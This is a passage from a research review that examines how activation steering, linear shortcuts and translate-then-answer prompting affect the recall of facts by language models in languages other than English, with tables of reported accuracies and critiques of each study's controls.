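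Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the question. From 500 translated sentence pairs per language, they fit a matrix T at each layer that turns the vector of a sentence into something as close as possible to the vector of its English translation. In a run in the query language, they then add the converted vector to the original one:

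new h = h + α · T h

The method, called INCLINE, uses a value of α between −1 and 1, tuned for each language and test. The tuned value does not always push the model's internal state toward English. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the best α was positive for Spanish and negative for Chinese.

The factual test used BLOOMZ 7B on MZsRE, a set of questions first used in research on editing what models know. The score counts exact matches with the right answer, so a bias toward certain letters can't explain a gain. Fitting a matrix to push the model's internal state toward English raised average accuracy across the languages from 40.0% to 43.2%. A fixed vector, the mean difference between English and non-English runs, raised it to 42.9%, so the matrix added only 0.3 percentage points.

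The same model scored 73.6% when Google Translate had first put the questions into English. Steering closed about a tenth of the gap between the model's unsteered score and that one. A score of 73.6% is surprisingly high for a model of this size answering from memory, so the prompts may have supplied some of the information. If so, the test overstates how much steering helps recall. The gain from steering also shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0 when the prompt included four worked examples. This suggests that steering helped partly by indicating what kind of answer to give, which examples can also do.

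Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, sort individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks by the languages that activate them. In a band of late layers, they weaken the neurons that several languages share and strengthen or weaken those that respond to only one. Their factual test is a multiple-choice quiz on Harry Potter from Chua and colleagues, with 300 questions in each of five languages. They also ran INCLINE on this quiz, with α fixed at 1.

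| Method | Model | Factual test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector toward English | BLOOMZ 7B | MZsRE | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| INCLINE, tuned strength | BLOOMZ 7B | MZsRE | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| INCLINE, fixed strength | Llama 3.1 8B | Harry Potter quiz | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| INCLINE, fixed strength | Qwen 2.5 7B | Harry Potter quiz | 53.7% | 28.4% |
| Neuron adjustment | Llama 3.1 8B | Harry Potter quiz | 51.6% | 52.6% |
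| Neuron adjustment | Qwen 2.5 7B | Harry Potter quiz | 53.7% | 55.5% |

The neuron adjustment raised accuracy by one point in Llama, or about three more right answers per language, and by just under two points in Qwen. Chance could easily produce differences that small. The study compares the method with other steering methods, but not with an equal adjustment to randomly chosen neurons.

The 25-point drop in Qwen's accuracy under INCLINE is much harder to dismiss. The method must have made nearly half of the previously correct answers wrong, or more if it corrected any others. Pokharel and colleagues chose the fixed strength because the INCLINE paper reported that it worked well for most languages. A tuned value would surely have done less damage, but tuning requires questions with known answers in every language.

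### Does the push have to be toward English?

Schut and colleagues offer some evidence that English has a special role. They built vectors for topics rather than languages, for example by subtracting the model's internal state for "hate" from its state for "love". They made these vectors from English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin text, then used them to get models to include 72 target words in sentences in those languages. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared and the text did not become repetitive. In four large models, vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the output language.

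This fits the idea that the models choose content words using internal representations close to English. English vectors might also work better because the models were trained on far more English and represent its words more cleanly. Either way, steering a model to use the word "animal" in a Dutch sentence does not show that steering would help it recall a fact.

A side experiment by Schut and colleagues comes closer to testing recall of facts. They asked models for the capitals of countries in two languages and blended the internal vectors from the two versions in varying proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies of the two languages, and all four models were most likely to give the city's name in English. The researchers accepted the name in either language, so a strong push toward English could produce answers that counted as correct but were in the wrong language.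 Multiple-choice tests can't reveal this problem.

Other results show that pushing away from English can help too. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. Their language vector runs from English to the query language. They usually added it to the English examples, so that the examples would resemble the question. (In a related reversal, Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, steers English prompts toward the answers a model gives in other languages.)

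Kirtane and Huang found average gains on every test across 19 languages and three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on two sets of math word problems rose from 61.0% to 65.9% (MGSM) and from 65.8% to 68.6% (MSVAMP), and accuracy on XNLI rose from 61.4% to 64.3%. None of these tests measures recall of stored facts, because each prompt contains the information needed to answer.

The study is still valuable here, because it includes the control that most of the others lack. On MGSM, Kirtane and Huang replaced each language's vector with a random one of the same length, or with the vector of another language:

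| Vector added (Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM) | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | |
| Most distant language | 62.1% | 1.1 |
| Random, same length | 62.4% | 1.4 |
| Closest language | 63.6% | 2.6 |
| The query language's own | 65.9% | 4.9 |

About 3.4 of the 4.9 points depend on using the right vector. The other 1.4 probably come partly from how the settings were chosen. For every vector, including the random ones, Kirtane and Huang tried several layers, strengths and positions on separate questions and kept a setting only if it beat the unsteered model there. On XNLI, random vectors produced 2.0 of the 2.9 points, though their lengths had not been matched. A gain of two or three points after this kind of search, like those on the factual tests, is therefore weak evidence that the vector itself matters unless the same search is also run with a random vector.

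Kirtane and Huang added the vector only to the question, which pushed questions in Swahili or Thai further from English, yet average accuracy on MGSM still rose to 63.9%. Lim and colleagues found that pushing away from English hurt performance. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different tasks and a random vector accounts for about half of that rise. Pokharel and colleagues also report that on two of their other tests, the internal vectors mostly moved further from English as average accuracy rose. The success of steering is therefore not good evidence by itself that the missing knowledge is stored in an English part of the model.

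### Why larger models gain less

In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, small models gained most from being pushed toward English. One might expect the opposite from their lens readings. The middle layers favour the English answer options in small models but shift toward the query language in large ones. In Gemma 2 27B, for example, the options in the query language overtake the English ones at about layer 22. If working outside English caused the errors, the large models should have had the most to gain from a push toward English.

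Lim and colleagues offer two possible reasons why steering improves larger models less. Larger models may already do so well that little is left to improve, or their internal vectors may be arranged less linearly, so that adding one fixed vector no longer has the same effect for every question. A recovery rate would help to separate these explanations, because it measures the share of misses that steering fixes. If limited room for improvement were the only reason, that share would be the same in large and small models.

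Other studies lean toward lack of room, at least for models of moderate size. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that larger BLOOMZ models gained more from INCLINE on MZsRE, even relative to their higher starting scores. BLOOMZ models are weak by current standards, and they had plenty of room. The results of Kirtane and Huang allow a rough version of the comparison for two sizes of Qwen 2.5:

| Test | Gain, 7B | As a share of its errors | Gain, 14B | As a share of its errors |
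|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 2.9 points | 9% | 2.7 points | 15% |
| MSVAMP | 1.5 points | 6% | 1.8 points | 10% |
| XNLI | 0.7 points | 3% | 1.9 points | 7% |

The larger model got rid of a greater share of its errors on all three tests. The gains are small, though, and they came from pushing toward the query language, so this is only indirect evidence about pushing toward English.

Neither reason fits the results for Qwen 2.5 32B well. On mMMLU and mHellaSwag, Lim and colleagues found signs that pushing this model toward English made its answers more consistent with those it gives in English, but less accurate. Lack of room for improvement would explain a gain of zero but not a loss, and a vector that had lost its meaning should not bring the answers closer to the English ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that a model of this size can store information in other languages independently of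 English. The push may then replace a right answer in the query language with a wrong one from English, which their consistency measure would count as an improvement.

Lim and colleagues don't report a breakage rate, which would show how often this happens. The risk should be greatest in models that answer some questions correctly in the query language but miss them in English, as the strongest models on INCLUDE-2.0 do.

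## How much is recovered by repairing one step of recall?

Steering toward English changes the model's processing in general, whereas Lu et al. and Wang et al. built repairs for single steps of recall. These repairs also test the two diagnoses, so the size and source of the gains both matter.

### The translation vector

The first repair by Lu and colleagues targets the conversion step. They had found that Llama 3.2 3B can often translate an answer that it fails to give when asked for the fact. Both tasks rely heavily on the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the neurons' activity in those blocks differs between the tasks, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.5 (1 would mean the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one). Lu and colleagues reasoned that the model has a good route for translating words but doesn't fully use it during recall.

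To push the model onto that route, they turned each answer in their dataset into a prompt such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". They then averaged the residual stream at the last token over all translation prompts, did the same for all recall prompts, and subtracted:

v = average of h(translation prompt) − average of h(recall prompt)

new h = h + v

Lu and colleagues used one vector for all relations and languages, though separate vectors for each language worked about as well. They tried layers 21 to 27, and adding the vector at layer 21 worked best.

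However, the difference also reflects the language and format of the prompts. The translation prompts are in English, end in a label and a colon, and call for a single word. The recall prompts are unfinished sentences, mostly in other languages. Adding the difference could therefore push the model toward English or one-word answers, as well as toward better translation.

### The recall vector

The second repair targets retrieval. Five worked examples in the prompt greatly improve recall, so Lu and colleagues tried to capture their effect in a vector. One such prompt asks for the main religion in each country, gives the answers for Kazakhstan, Afghanistan, Mexico, Thailand and Japan, and leaves South Korea blank. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of these prompts over all relations and languages, and added twice the average to runs without examples:

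new h = h + 2 · average of h(five-example prompt)

They add this vector at layer 3 of 28, before the last position has received most of the question's content. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject and relation words did the most damage in layers 10 to 20. So the vector can change what happens at the last position without erasing the question, which later layers can still read from the earlier positions.

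Lu and colleagues subtract nothing when computing this vector, so it contains everything typical of the end of such a prompt, including any signal that a short answer comes next. They find it surprising that a single vector helps with ten relations and five languages, but this would be less surprising if the vector mostly marked where an answer should begin.

### Results by language

The dataset has 2,862 fact triples, or 477 facts in each of six languages. They cover ten relations, including currencies, religions, musicians' instruments and the colours of objects. OpenAI's o1 model generated the facts and the prompts, and Lu and colleagues checked them by hand. They built the vectors from 962 questions, used 287 others to choose layers and strengths, and tested on the remaining 1,495. When they combined the two vectors, they moved the translation vector to layer 25 and doubled it.

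| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.39% | 24.70% | 36.25% | 41.83% |
| Japanese | 6.45% | 19.49% | 31.45% | 33.87% |
| Korean | 10.48% | 24.19% | 29.03% | 29.03% |
| French | 46.40% | 47.20% | 46.00% | 48.40% |
| Spanish | 36.16% | 41.20% | 54.00% | 52.80% |
| All five | 20.07% | 31.50% | 39.37% | 41.22% |
| English | 61.29% | 58.87% | 72.18% | 63.71% |

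These figures come from the appendix. The gains from the two vectors together are slightly smaller in the main text, at 37.6 points for the lowest-scoring language and 19.04 on average, compared with 39.4 and 21.2 in the table. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some of their other comparisons average three random splits of the data, which may account for it.

The translation vector closes 28% of the gap to the original English accuracy, the recall vector closes 47%, and the two together close 51%. The recall vector also raises English accuracy by nearly 11 points, so with that vector the other languages are still 33 points behind English, compared with 41 before.

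The gains vary greatly by language. Chinese, Japanese and Korean account for about four-fifths of the additional right answers. In French, using both vectors raises the number of right answers from 116 to 121 out of 250, a difference that could easily be chance, and using the recall vector alone lowers it to 115.

The Spanish gain is uncertain because the test set has 250 Spanish questions, but the two percentages published for the unmodified model in Spanish fit a total of 224. If 26 questions are missing, the true starting accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 43%, and the gain from both vectors could be anywhere from 10 to 20 points. The average for all five languages would change by less than two points.

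Lu and colleagues report no recovery or breakage rates. The missing breakage rate hardly matters in Chinese, where the model started with only six right answers to lose. In French, the repair could have made many right answers wrong and still produced the net gain of five. The recovery rate is unknown even in Chinese, because some of the new right answers may be to questions that the model got wrong in English.

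The study also doesn't compare its vector with others of the same length. A random vector would be unlikely to produce a 21-point gain, so a more useful control would be a vector averaged over five-example prompts for a task that involves no facts, such as spelling words backwards. If that vector worked nearly as well, the gain would have little to do with factual recall.

### Do the two vectors repair different steps?

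Lu and colleagues also counted how often the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, and how often those runs ended in a right answer in the query language (the conversion rate).

| Measure, five languages | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answer on top at layer 21 | 29.3% | 33.5% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| Conversion rate | 39.6% | 67.7% | 61.1% | 61.3% |

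(The appendix has a starting conversion rate of 49.45%, which is the average of the other four languages without Chinese. The main text uses 39.56%, which includes it.)

The translation vector mainly improves conversion, as intended. It raises the conversion rate by 28 points and the share of English answers by only 4. Some French and Spanish answers are spelled exactly as in English, so converting them is trivial, but Lu and colleagues found that most of the improvement remained when they excluded them.

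The recall vector's effect is harder to reconcile with the idea of two separate faults. The vector helps the model form the English answer, as intended, but it also raises the conversion rate by more than 21 percentage points. In Chinese, the rate rises from zero to 59%, although the vector is added at layer 3, long before any conversion. Part of the increase could come from a change in the mix of questions, since the additional English answers may be easier to convert. But that is unlikely to explain the whole rise in Chinese, where the model without the vector correctly converted none of the roughly 45 answers it formed in English.

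The effects on accuracy overlap too. The translation vector adds 11.4 points on its own but only 1.9 on top of the recall vector. This suggests that both vectors partly correct the same problem, which may be that the model doesn't treat the prompt as a request for an answer.

The prompts make this plausible. Besides the Chinese statements that can continue as questions, some of the published examples in other languages are faulty:

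- The Japanese prompt about elephants, 象は生物学的に分類される, is a complete sentence meaning "Elephants are classified biologically". It leaves no gap for "mammal". The Korean version has the same fault.
- The Korean prompt about the *Iliad* asks in which language "Greek" was originally written, and never mentions the *Iliad*.
- The French prompt about Canada's official language ends in "est l'", which fits "anglais" but not "français". The grammar thus helps to select the expected answer, though Canada has both official languages.

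These faults would lower the starting accuracy in Japanese and Korean and raise it in French. A vector that marks the beginning of an answer could also correct many of the errors caused by the incomplete or misleading prompts. The facts recovered in those cases would have been missed because of the prompt, not because the model failed to retrieve them.

### KLAR, a dataset of complete questions

Wang and colleagues' dataset, KLAR, avoids part of this problem because every prompt is a full question followed by "The answer is:". It contains 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations. They took the facts from an earlier test, BMLAMA17, which often places the answer in the middle of a sentence, where a model that writes from left to right can't use the words that come after it. They removed relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another, and those with fewer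 than 30 facts.

GPT-3.5 wrote five question templates per relation and translated them into the other 16 languages. Wang and colleagues reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese translations by hand and checked the rest by translating them back into English. Some odd questions remain, and one of their examples of a failure in French asks for the capital of Medina, which is normally the name of a city. The dataset is also concentrated on a few relations, with 602 questions about official languages and only 35 about places of birth.

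Studies of these failures now commonly use KLAR as a test. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,742 facts from KLAR. Manev's smaller, fact-checked benchmark is based on KLAR. It covers seven relations and includes languages that KLAR lacks, such as German and Bulgarian.

Lu and colleagues also tested their two vectors on KLAR. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose in 11 of the 12 languages they tested, by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. They don't say whether they used KLAR's own templates. If they did, the faulty Japanese and Korean prompts could not be the main cause of these gains, and gains this large would count against the idea that the vectors mainly compensate for unfinished prompts. They would not rule it out, because a model can still respond to "The answer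 is:" with something other than a short answer.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 3B, a model from another developer, and found improvements in most languages on both datasets. Accuracy fell in Catalan for Llama, and in Dutch and Vietnamese for Qwen. They suggest that the models may be weak in those languages. The models may also have had more right answers to lose there. Llama 2, at least, scores above its own KLAR average in all three languages.

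### A linear shortcut past the last layers

To avoid errors in the conversion step, Wang and colleagues replace the last layers with something simpler. The model runs normally up to layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2, or layer 21 of 24 in a small BLOOM model. An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, then produces a substitute for the final vector:

final h = β · W · h + b

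Wang and colleagues derive W and b from 25 questions per relation that the model answered correctly in the query language. For each question, they calculate how a small change in each number of the layer-30 vector would change each number of the final vector. W is the average of these sensitivities. The constant b is the average part of the final vector that W doesn't account for. Together they form a linear approximation of what the last layers do when the model answers correctly.

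Each language has one map, shared by all relations. The multiplier β corrects for this method's known tendency to underestimate how much the final vector changes. Its value ranges from 1.00 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan. In the Canada question from the beginning, the shortcut changes the answer from 多伦多 (Toronto) to 渥太华 (Ottawa).

The shortcut skips less of the conversion step than the idea behind it suggests. According to Wang and colleagues' own readings, Llama 2 starts converting from English to the query language around layer 28, so the conversion is well under way by layer 30. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, much of W's effect is probably to pass on the layer-30 vector with little change. The shortcut may therefore work mostly by strengthening the answer already favoured at layer 30 and limiting what the last two layers can add.

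The table shows accuracy on KLAR in the languages that both models share. The averages cover all 12 languages tested in Llama 2 and all 7 in BLOOM, including English.

| Language | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | BLOOM, before | BLOOM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.41% | 85.06% | 46.81% | 58.24% |
| Catalan | 76.96% | 80.54% | 41.50% | 48.40% |
| Chinese | 53.88% | 61.40% | 35.54% | 43.89% |
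| French | 78.14% | 82.46% | 46.88% | 56.03% |
| Spanish | 78.44% | 81.16% | 43.56% | 54.84% |
| Vietnamese | 73.26% | 77.56% | 56.82% | 62.38% |
| Average | 71.47% | 76.08% | 43.24% | 51.67% |

Accuracy rose in every language. In Llama 2, the largest gains were in Chinese (7.5 points) and Japanese (7.4 points, from 63.05% to 70.45%). Llama 2's average across languages other than English rose from 70.6% to 75.3%, closing 43% of the gap to the original English accuracy. But because English improved too, the gap between English and the other languages shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.8.

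In BLOOM, English gained more from the shortcut than any other language, even though an English answer needs no conversion from English. The shortcut made BLOOM more accurate, but it also widened the gap between English and the average of the other six languages from 4.2 points to 7.7.

The BLOOM average also depends heavily on one relation. Accuracy on questions about which continent a place is in rose from 18.73% to 55.73%. Wang and colleagues give each relation equal weight, and without this one the average gain would fall from 8.4 points to 6.9. There are few continents, so a map that favours continent names could raise this score a great deal without helping the model recall facts about particular places.

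### Did the shortcut see the test questions?

Wang and colleagues evaluate the shortcut on "all KLAR samples", which include the examples they used to derive it. They used 25 examples for each of 20 relations, so up to 500 of the 2,619 test facts (19%) may also have been used to derive the shortcut. The share is much higher for the smallest relations. For example, Llama 2 correctly recalls on average only about 19 of the 35 places of birth in a given language, and the examples used to derive the shortcut may well have included all of those.

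This overlap can't create gains directly, because the model had already answered all of those questions correctly, but it could make breakage look smaller than it is. If the shortcut breaks 5% of right answers in general but none of the fitting examples, the overlap would hide up to 25 broken facts in each language. That is about 1 percentage point of accuracy, and somewhat more in an average that gives small relations the same weight as large ones. The true effect is probably smaller, because the map is an average over hundreds of examples, calculated from the model's own layers, and so can't easily memorise individual facts.

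How the settings were chosen is a greater worry. For each language, Wang and colleagues searched for the layer, value of β and number of fitting examples that gave the highest accuracy. For Llama 2, they searched 13 layers, 21 values of β and 4 sample sizes, or 1,092 combinations per language. They mention no separate set of questions for this search. If they used the test questions, some of the published gain comes from picking the combination that happened to suit those questions. In Kirtane and Huang's experiment, even random vectors produced a gain of 1.4 points after a search on separate questions.

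An average gain of 4.6 points in Llama 2 is large enough that some of it would probably remain in a test on held-out facts, especially since accuracy rose in all 12 languages and all 20 relations. But the figure itself isn't reliable. Deriving the map from half of the facts, choosing the settings on a quarter and testing on the rest would show how much of the gain is real, with little extra work. Lu and colleagues split their data in roughly this way, which makes their larger gains more credible than the shortcut's, despite the problems with their prompts.

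### Repairing the subject instead

A third kind of repair acts before the model looks up the fact. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* adds the subject's English name to the prompt, which improves accuracy on KLAR. The gains are largest in smaller models and in models trained mostly on English.

Another test in that study replaced the English name with a Spanish or Japanese one in two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 13 billion). Japanese names helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly in the models trained mostly on English. Naming the subject twice therefore substantially improves accuracy only if the second name is in a language that the model handles well, or at least in one close to its internal representations.

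### Newer and larger models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the shortcut on a newer model or of Lu and colleagues' vectors on a model much larger than 3 billion parameters. Recent work supports the diagnosis more than it supports the repairs. In its unmodified model, *PolyFact* finds the late failure that Wang and colleagues describe, with the right answer ranking high in English but low in the query language.

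The closest test of a similar repair on larger models concerns judging claims rather than recalling facts. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters whether 1,500 claims were true or false, in English and seven other languages. Their method, RoSh, shifts and rotates the residual stream at the answer position in up to three layers:

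new h = (h − query-language average) · R + English average

R is the rotation that best aligns the vectors of claims in the query language with the vectors of the same claims in English. A rotation preserves all distances between vectors, so R can only turn the information about a claim toward the direction that the model's last step uses, without adding or removing any.

Ahmad and colleagues derived the rotations and chose the layers on half of the claims, then tested on the other half. They measured how often a true claim scores higher than a false one, where chance is 0.5. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the repair raised this rate from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic, compared with 0.857 in English before the repair. A fixed preference for one answer could explain the gains on two-option tests discussed earlier, but it can't explain this rise, because adding the same amount to every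 score doesn't change their order.

On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap on this measure. The effect on verdict accuracy was much smaller, a rise from 72.7% to 75.7%. Among claims that the models judged correctly in English, the share they got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. This is a net change, so the breakage rate is again unknown.

The controls are stronger than in either of the recall studies. Rotations derived from mismatched pairs of claims did worse in every model. An unrestricted matrix fitted to the same correctly matched pairs made the results worse than no intervention. Evidently, a more flexible map can do harm when it has thousands of dimensions and is fitted to only 750 examples. The shortcut is less prone to this problem because Wang and colleagues calculate its matrix from the model's own layers instead of fitting it freely.

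RoSh shows that a repair late in the process can work on unseen claims in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But a true-or-false question already contains the proposed answer, so the model only has to recognise, for example, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, without having to produce the name and write it in Chinese.

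## Does translating the question into English first work better?

The repairs to single steps of recall need a model whose internal vectors researchers can read and change. Translation needs only a prompt. In translate-then-answer, the question goes into English, the model answers it there, and the answer goes back into the query language. For the Canada question, the full version has three steps:

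1. The model receives 加拿大的首都在哪里？ with a request to translate it, and writes "Where is the capital of Canada?"
2. It receives only that English sentence, and answers "Ottawa".
3. It receives "Ottawa" with a request to translate it into Chinese, and writes 渥太华.

In the second step, the model answers the question as it would for an English speaker. With perfect translations, it would therefore be as accurate in Chinese as in English. It would recover every fact it can give in English but lose any fact it knows only in Chinese, because the model never tries to recall the answer from the Chinese question. In practice, an answer is usually right only if all three steps succeed. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of answers would be right.

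### Variants of the method

The oldest variant, translate-test, uses a separate translation system. Gains from it are hard to interpret because the translator was trained on large collections of translated text that may not have been in the language model's training data. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed the separate translator with a method they called self-translate. They showed a model four sample translations, had it translate each part of the question, and then had it answer the English version.

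| Variant | Who translates the question | Prompts to the model | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-test | A separate system | One | English, unless the system translates it back |
| Self-translate | The model | Two | English |
| Three-step chain | The model | Three | Query language |
| Single prompt | The model, within one reply | One | Either |
| English reasoning | Nobody has to | One | Usually the query language |

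Etxaniz and colleagues tested seven base models, which continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. All seven had higher average accuracy over five tasks when they first translated the questions into English themselves. The largest, LLaMA 30B, improved from 43.1% to 46.6%. Using a separate translator raised accuracy further, though its advantage was smaller for larger models.

None of the five tasks tests recall of stored facts, and the comparison changed more than the language of the question. The self-translate runs used English task prompts, while many of the direct runs used prompts translated into the query language with Google Translate. Human translators had produced the test questions from English, so translating them back may partly restore the original wording. The same advantage could arise on any factual test built by translating English questions.

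Models that follow instructions can translate the question and answer it in one reply. *No One Fits All* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model translate the question, reason step by step, and then answer. Because this prompt adds reasoning as well as translation, isolating the effect of English requires a comparison with step-by-step reasoning in the query language.

### How the chain breaks

Lu and colleagues ran the three-step chain on Llama 3.2 3B, the model they had repaired with vectors. They published four failures from Chinese:

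| Meaning of the Chinese prompt | The model's English version | Its English answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog is biologically classified as a | The frog is classified as a biological species | A definition of "species" | Amphibian |
| The language *Notre-Dame de Paris* was originally written in is | The original language used in Notre Dame Cathedral was | Latin | French |
| The language family to which Māori belongs is | The language family to which the Moli language belongs is | The Moli language family | Austronesian |
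| The language family to which Hebrew belongs is | The language family to which Hebrew belongs is | Afro-Asiatic | Afro-Asiatic |

The Chinese sentence about the frog stops where the answer belongs, but its English translation is already complete, so the model went on to explain what a species is instead of answering. This failure comes from using unfinished sentences as prompts, and a full question would probably avoid it.

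巴黎圣母院 is the Chinese name of both the cathedral and Victor Hugo's novel. Chinese writers normally put book titles in the marks 《》, but the prompt had none. Only the verb, 编写 ("to write" or "to compile"), pointed to the book, and it was lost in translation. "Latin" was a sensible answer to the translated question, which was no longer clearly about the novel.

The Māori failure started in the first step, where the model turned 毛利 into "Moli", a language that doesn't seem to exist. Lu and colleagues place the failure in the second and third steps, but by then knowledge about Māori could not help.

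In the Hebrew example, the model had the right English answer but translated it into Chinese as 非洲-亚洲语族, literally "African-Asian language group", instead of the standard term 亚非语系. A Chinese reader would probably understand it, so this failure is partly due to strict scoring.

Translating the answers back from English could lose many correct ones. This model answered 61% of the test questions correctly in English, and it correctly translated 56% of the answers when it saw them as single words. If the two were independent, the chain would answer about 34% of the questions correctly, even with every question translated perfectly. That rough estimate is still above the 20% the model managed when asked directly, but Lu and colleagues' two vectors together did better than the chain.

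Other small models of that period were also weaker at translating out of English. Chua and colleagues scored translations between English and four European languages with COMET, a measure that predicts human ratings. Mistral 7B scored 86.9 when translating into English but only 77.8 when translating out of it, while Google Translate scored 89.0 and 88.8.

Larger models seem to have much less trouble carrying an answer from one language to another when the answer is in the prompt. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia passage in its source language, it answered 94.3% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in both the source language and another one.

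### Demonstrations that made accuracy worse

Chua and colleagues tested translate-then-answer on a mixed-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They put the question and each of the four options into a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Before each question, the model saw five worked examples. The ordinary examples were in English, while each translate-then-answer example gave a mixed-language question, its English version and then the answer.

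| Model | English exam, no examples | Mixed exam, no examples | Mixed exam, English examples | Mixed exam, translate-then-answer examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 42.0% | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 47.9% | 49.5% | 42.3% |

Mistral did worse with the translation examples than with no examples, apparently mostly because of the format. Chua and colleagues saw models translate the question and then keep writing without choosing an option. Their usual scoring for open models compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so it always produces an answer, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that has to write out a translation first may not give an answer to score.

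These three models date from 2023. The result shows that they were bad at carrying out a two-part request, but it is weak evidence about whether they would have answered the translated questions correctly.

### Factual questions in instruction-tuned models

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They tested six models that follow instructions well, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, with a single prompt written entirely in the query language. For example, a Japanese question came with a Japanese instruction to translate it into English, answer it, and translate the answer back.

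They used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of facts from the database Wikidata. Unlike the topics in ECLeKTic, the subjects in CLIKE have Wikipedia articles in all 13 of its languages, so a model has probably met them in the query language too. The table gives the gain over asking the question directly:

| What the prompt asks the model to do | Gain on CLIKE | Gain on ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the query language | 7 points | 6 points |
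| Translate into English, answer, translate back | 12 points | 9 points |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 16 points | 15 points |

Translation works in these models, but reasoning in the query language achieves more than half of the same gain. Using English adds the remaining 5 points on CLIKE and 3 on ECLeKTic. Diskind and colleagues conclude that changing the language matters more than the reasoning. Their figures support this when the model chooses the language, but not when it has to use English.

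ECLeKTic is a harsh test of translating into English, because few of its questions have English as their source language. For a question about a German voice actor, translating from Japanese into English only moves the model from one unhelpful language to another. Unsurprisingly, letting the model choose the language worked better. More surprisingly, free choice (53.1%) also beat telling the model to use the true source language (51.0%). Perhaps thinking about where a fact comes from helps the model recall it, whatever language it then uses. If so, some of the 15 points did not come from changing the language.

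These are net gains, so it is unknown how often translating first turned a right answer into a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the scoring, and it accepted any phrasing equivalent to the right answer. It may have given credit for some answers that stayed in English.

Translating the question into English may help the strongest models only a little. *Macaron* (2026) compares English and local-language versions of questions that require cultural knowledge and reasoning. On multiple choice, closed models that reason before answering scored 82.4% in English and 81.1% in the local language. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 0.4 points. The gaps were larger in open-weight models, so translation could help them more.

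### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports that open multilingual reasoning models reason in English by default, whatever language the user writes in. Bajpai (2025) found in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* that two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often switched to English partway through, even when the prompt was entirely in another language.

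*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines how this works in the s1 models, which are Qwen 2.5 models further trained on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning, mostly in mathematics and science. Given mathematics problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese, the models wrote at least 92.5% of their reasoning sentences purely in English. In most of the rest, they quoted a phrase from the problem and worked out its meaning. For example, in a problem about rolls of fibre for a robe, the model quoted the Japanese for "use half of that for the white fibre" and took "that" to mean the blue fibre.

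Unlike the three-step chain, this approach keeps the original wording available, so the model can return to it if its first reading makes no sense. In the chain, the step that produced "Latin" received only the words "Notre Dame Cathedral".

English reasoning can't make up for a question that the model reads badly, however. The same study forced the 14-billion-parameter model to reason in particular languages on the MGSM mathematics problems:

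| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% |

When the model reasons in English, changing the question from English to Swahili lowers its score by 35 points, while changing the reasoning to Swahili for an English question lowers it by only 10. For this model, most of the loss comes from reading the question, so a good translator should help most at that step.

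*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in ten languages. Translating every question into English raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 35.8%. Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu each gained between 10 and 16 points, but average accuracy across the other seven languages fell slightly.

Machine translation doesn't restore all the lost accuracy, even where it helps a lot. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%. The model scored 80% on the English originals, so translation closed about 53% of the gap. The model was given the evidence, so none of the loss came from failing to recall a fact.

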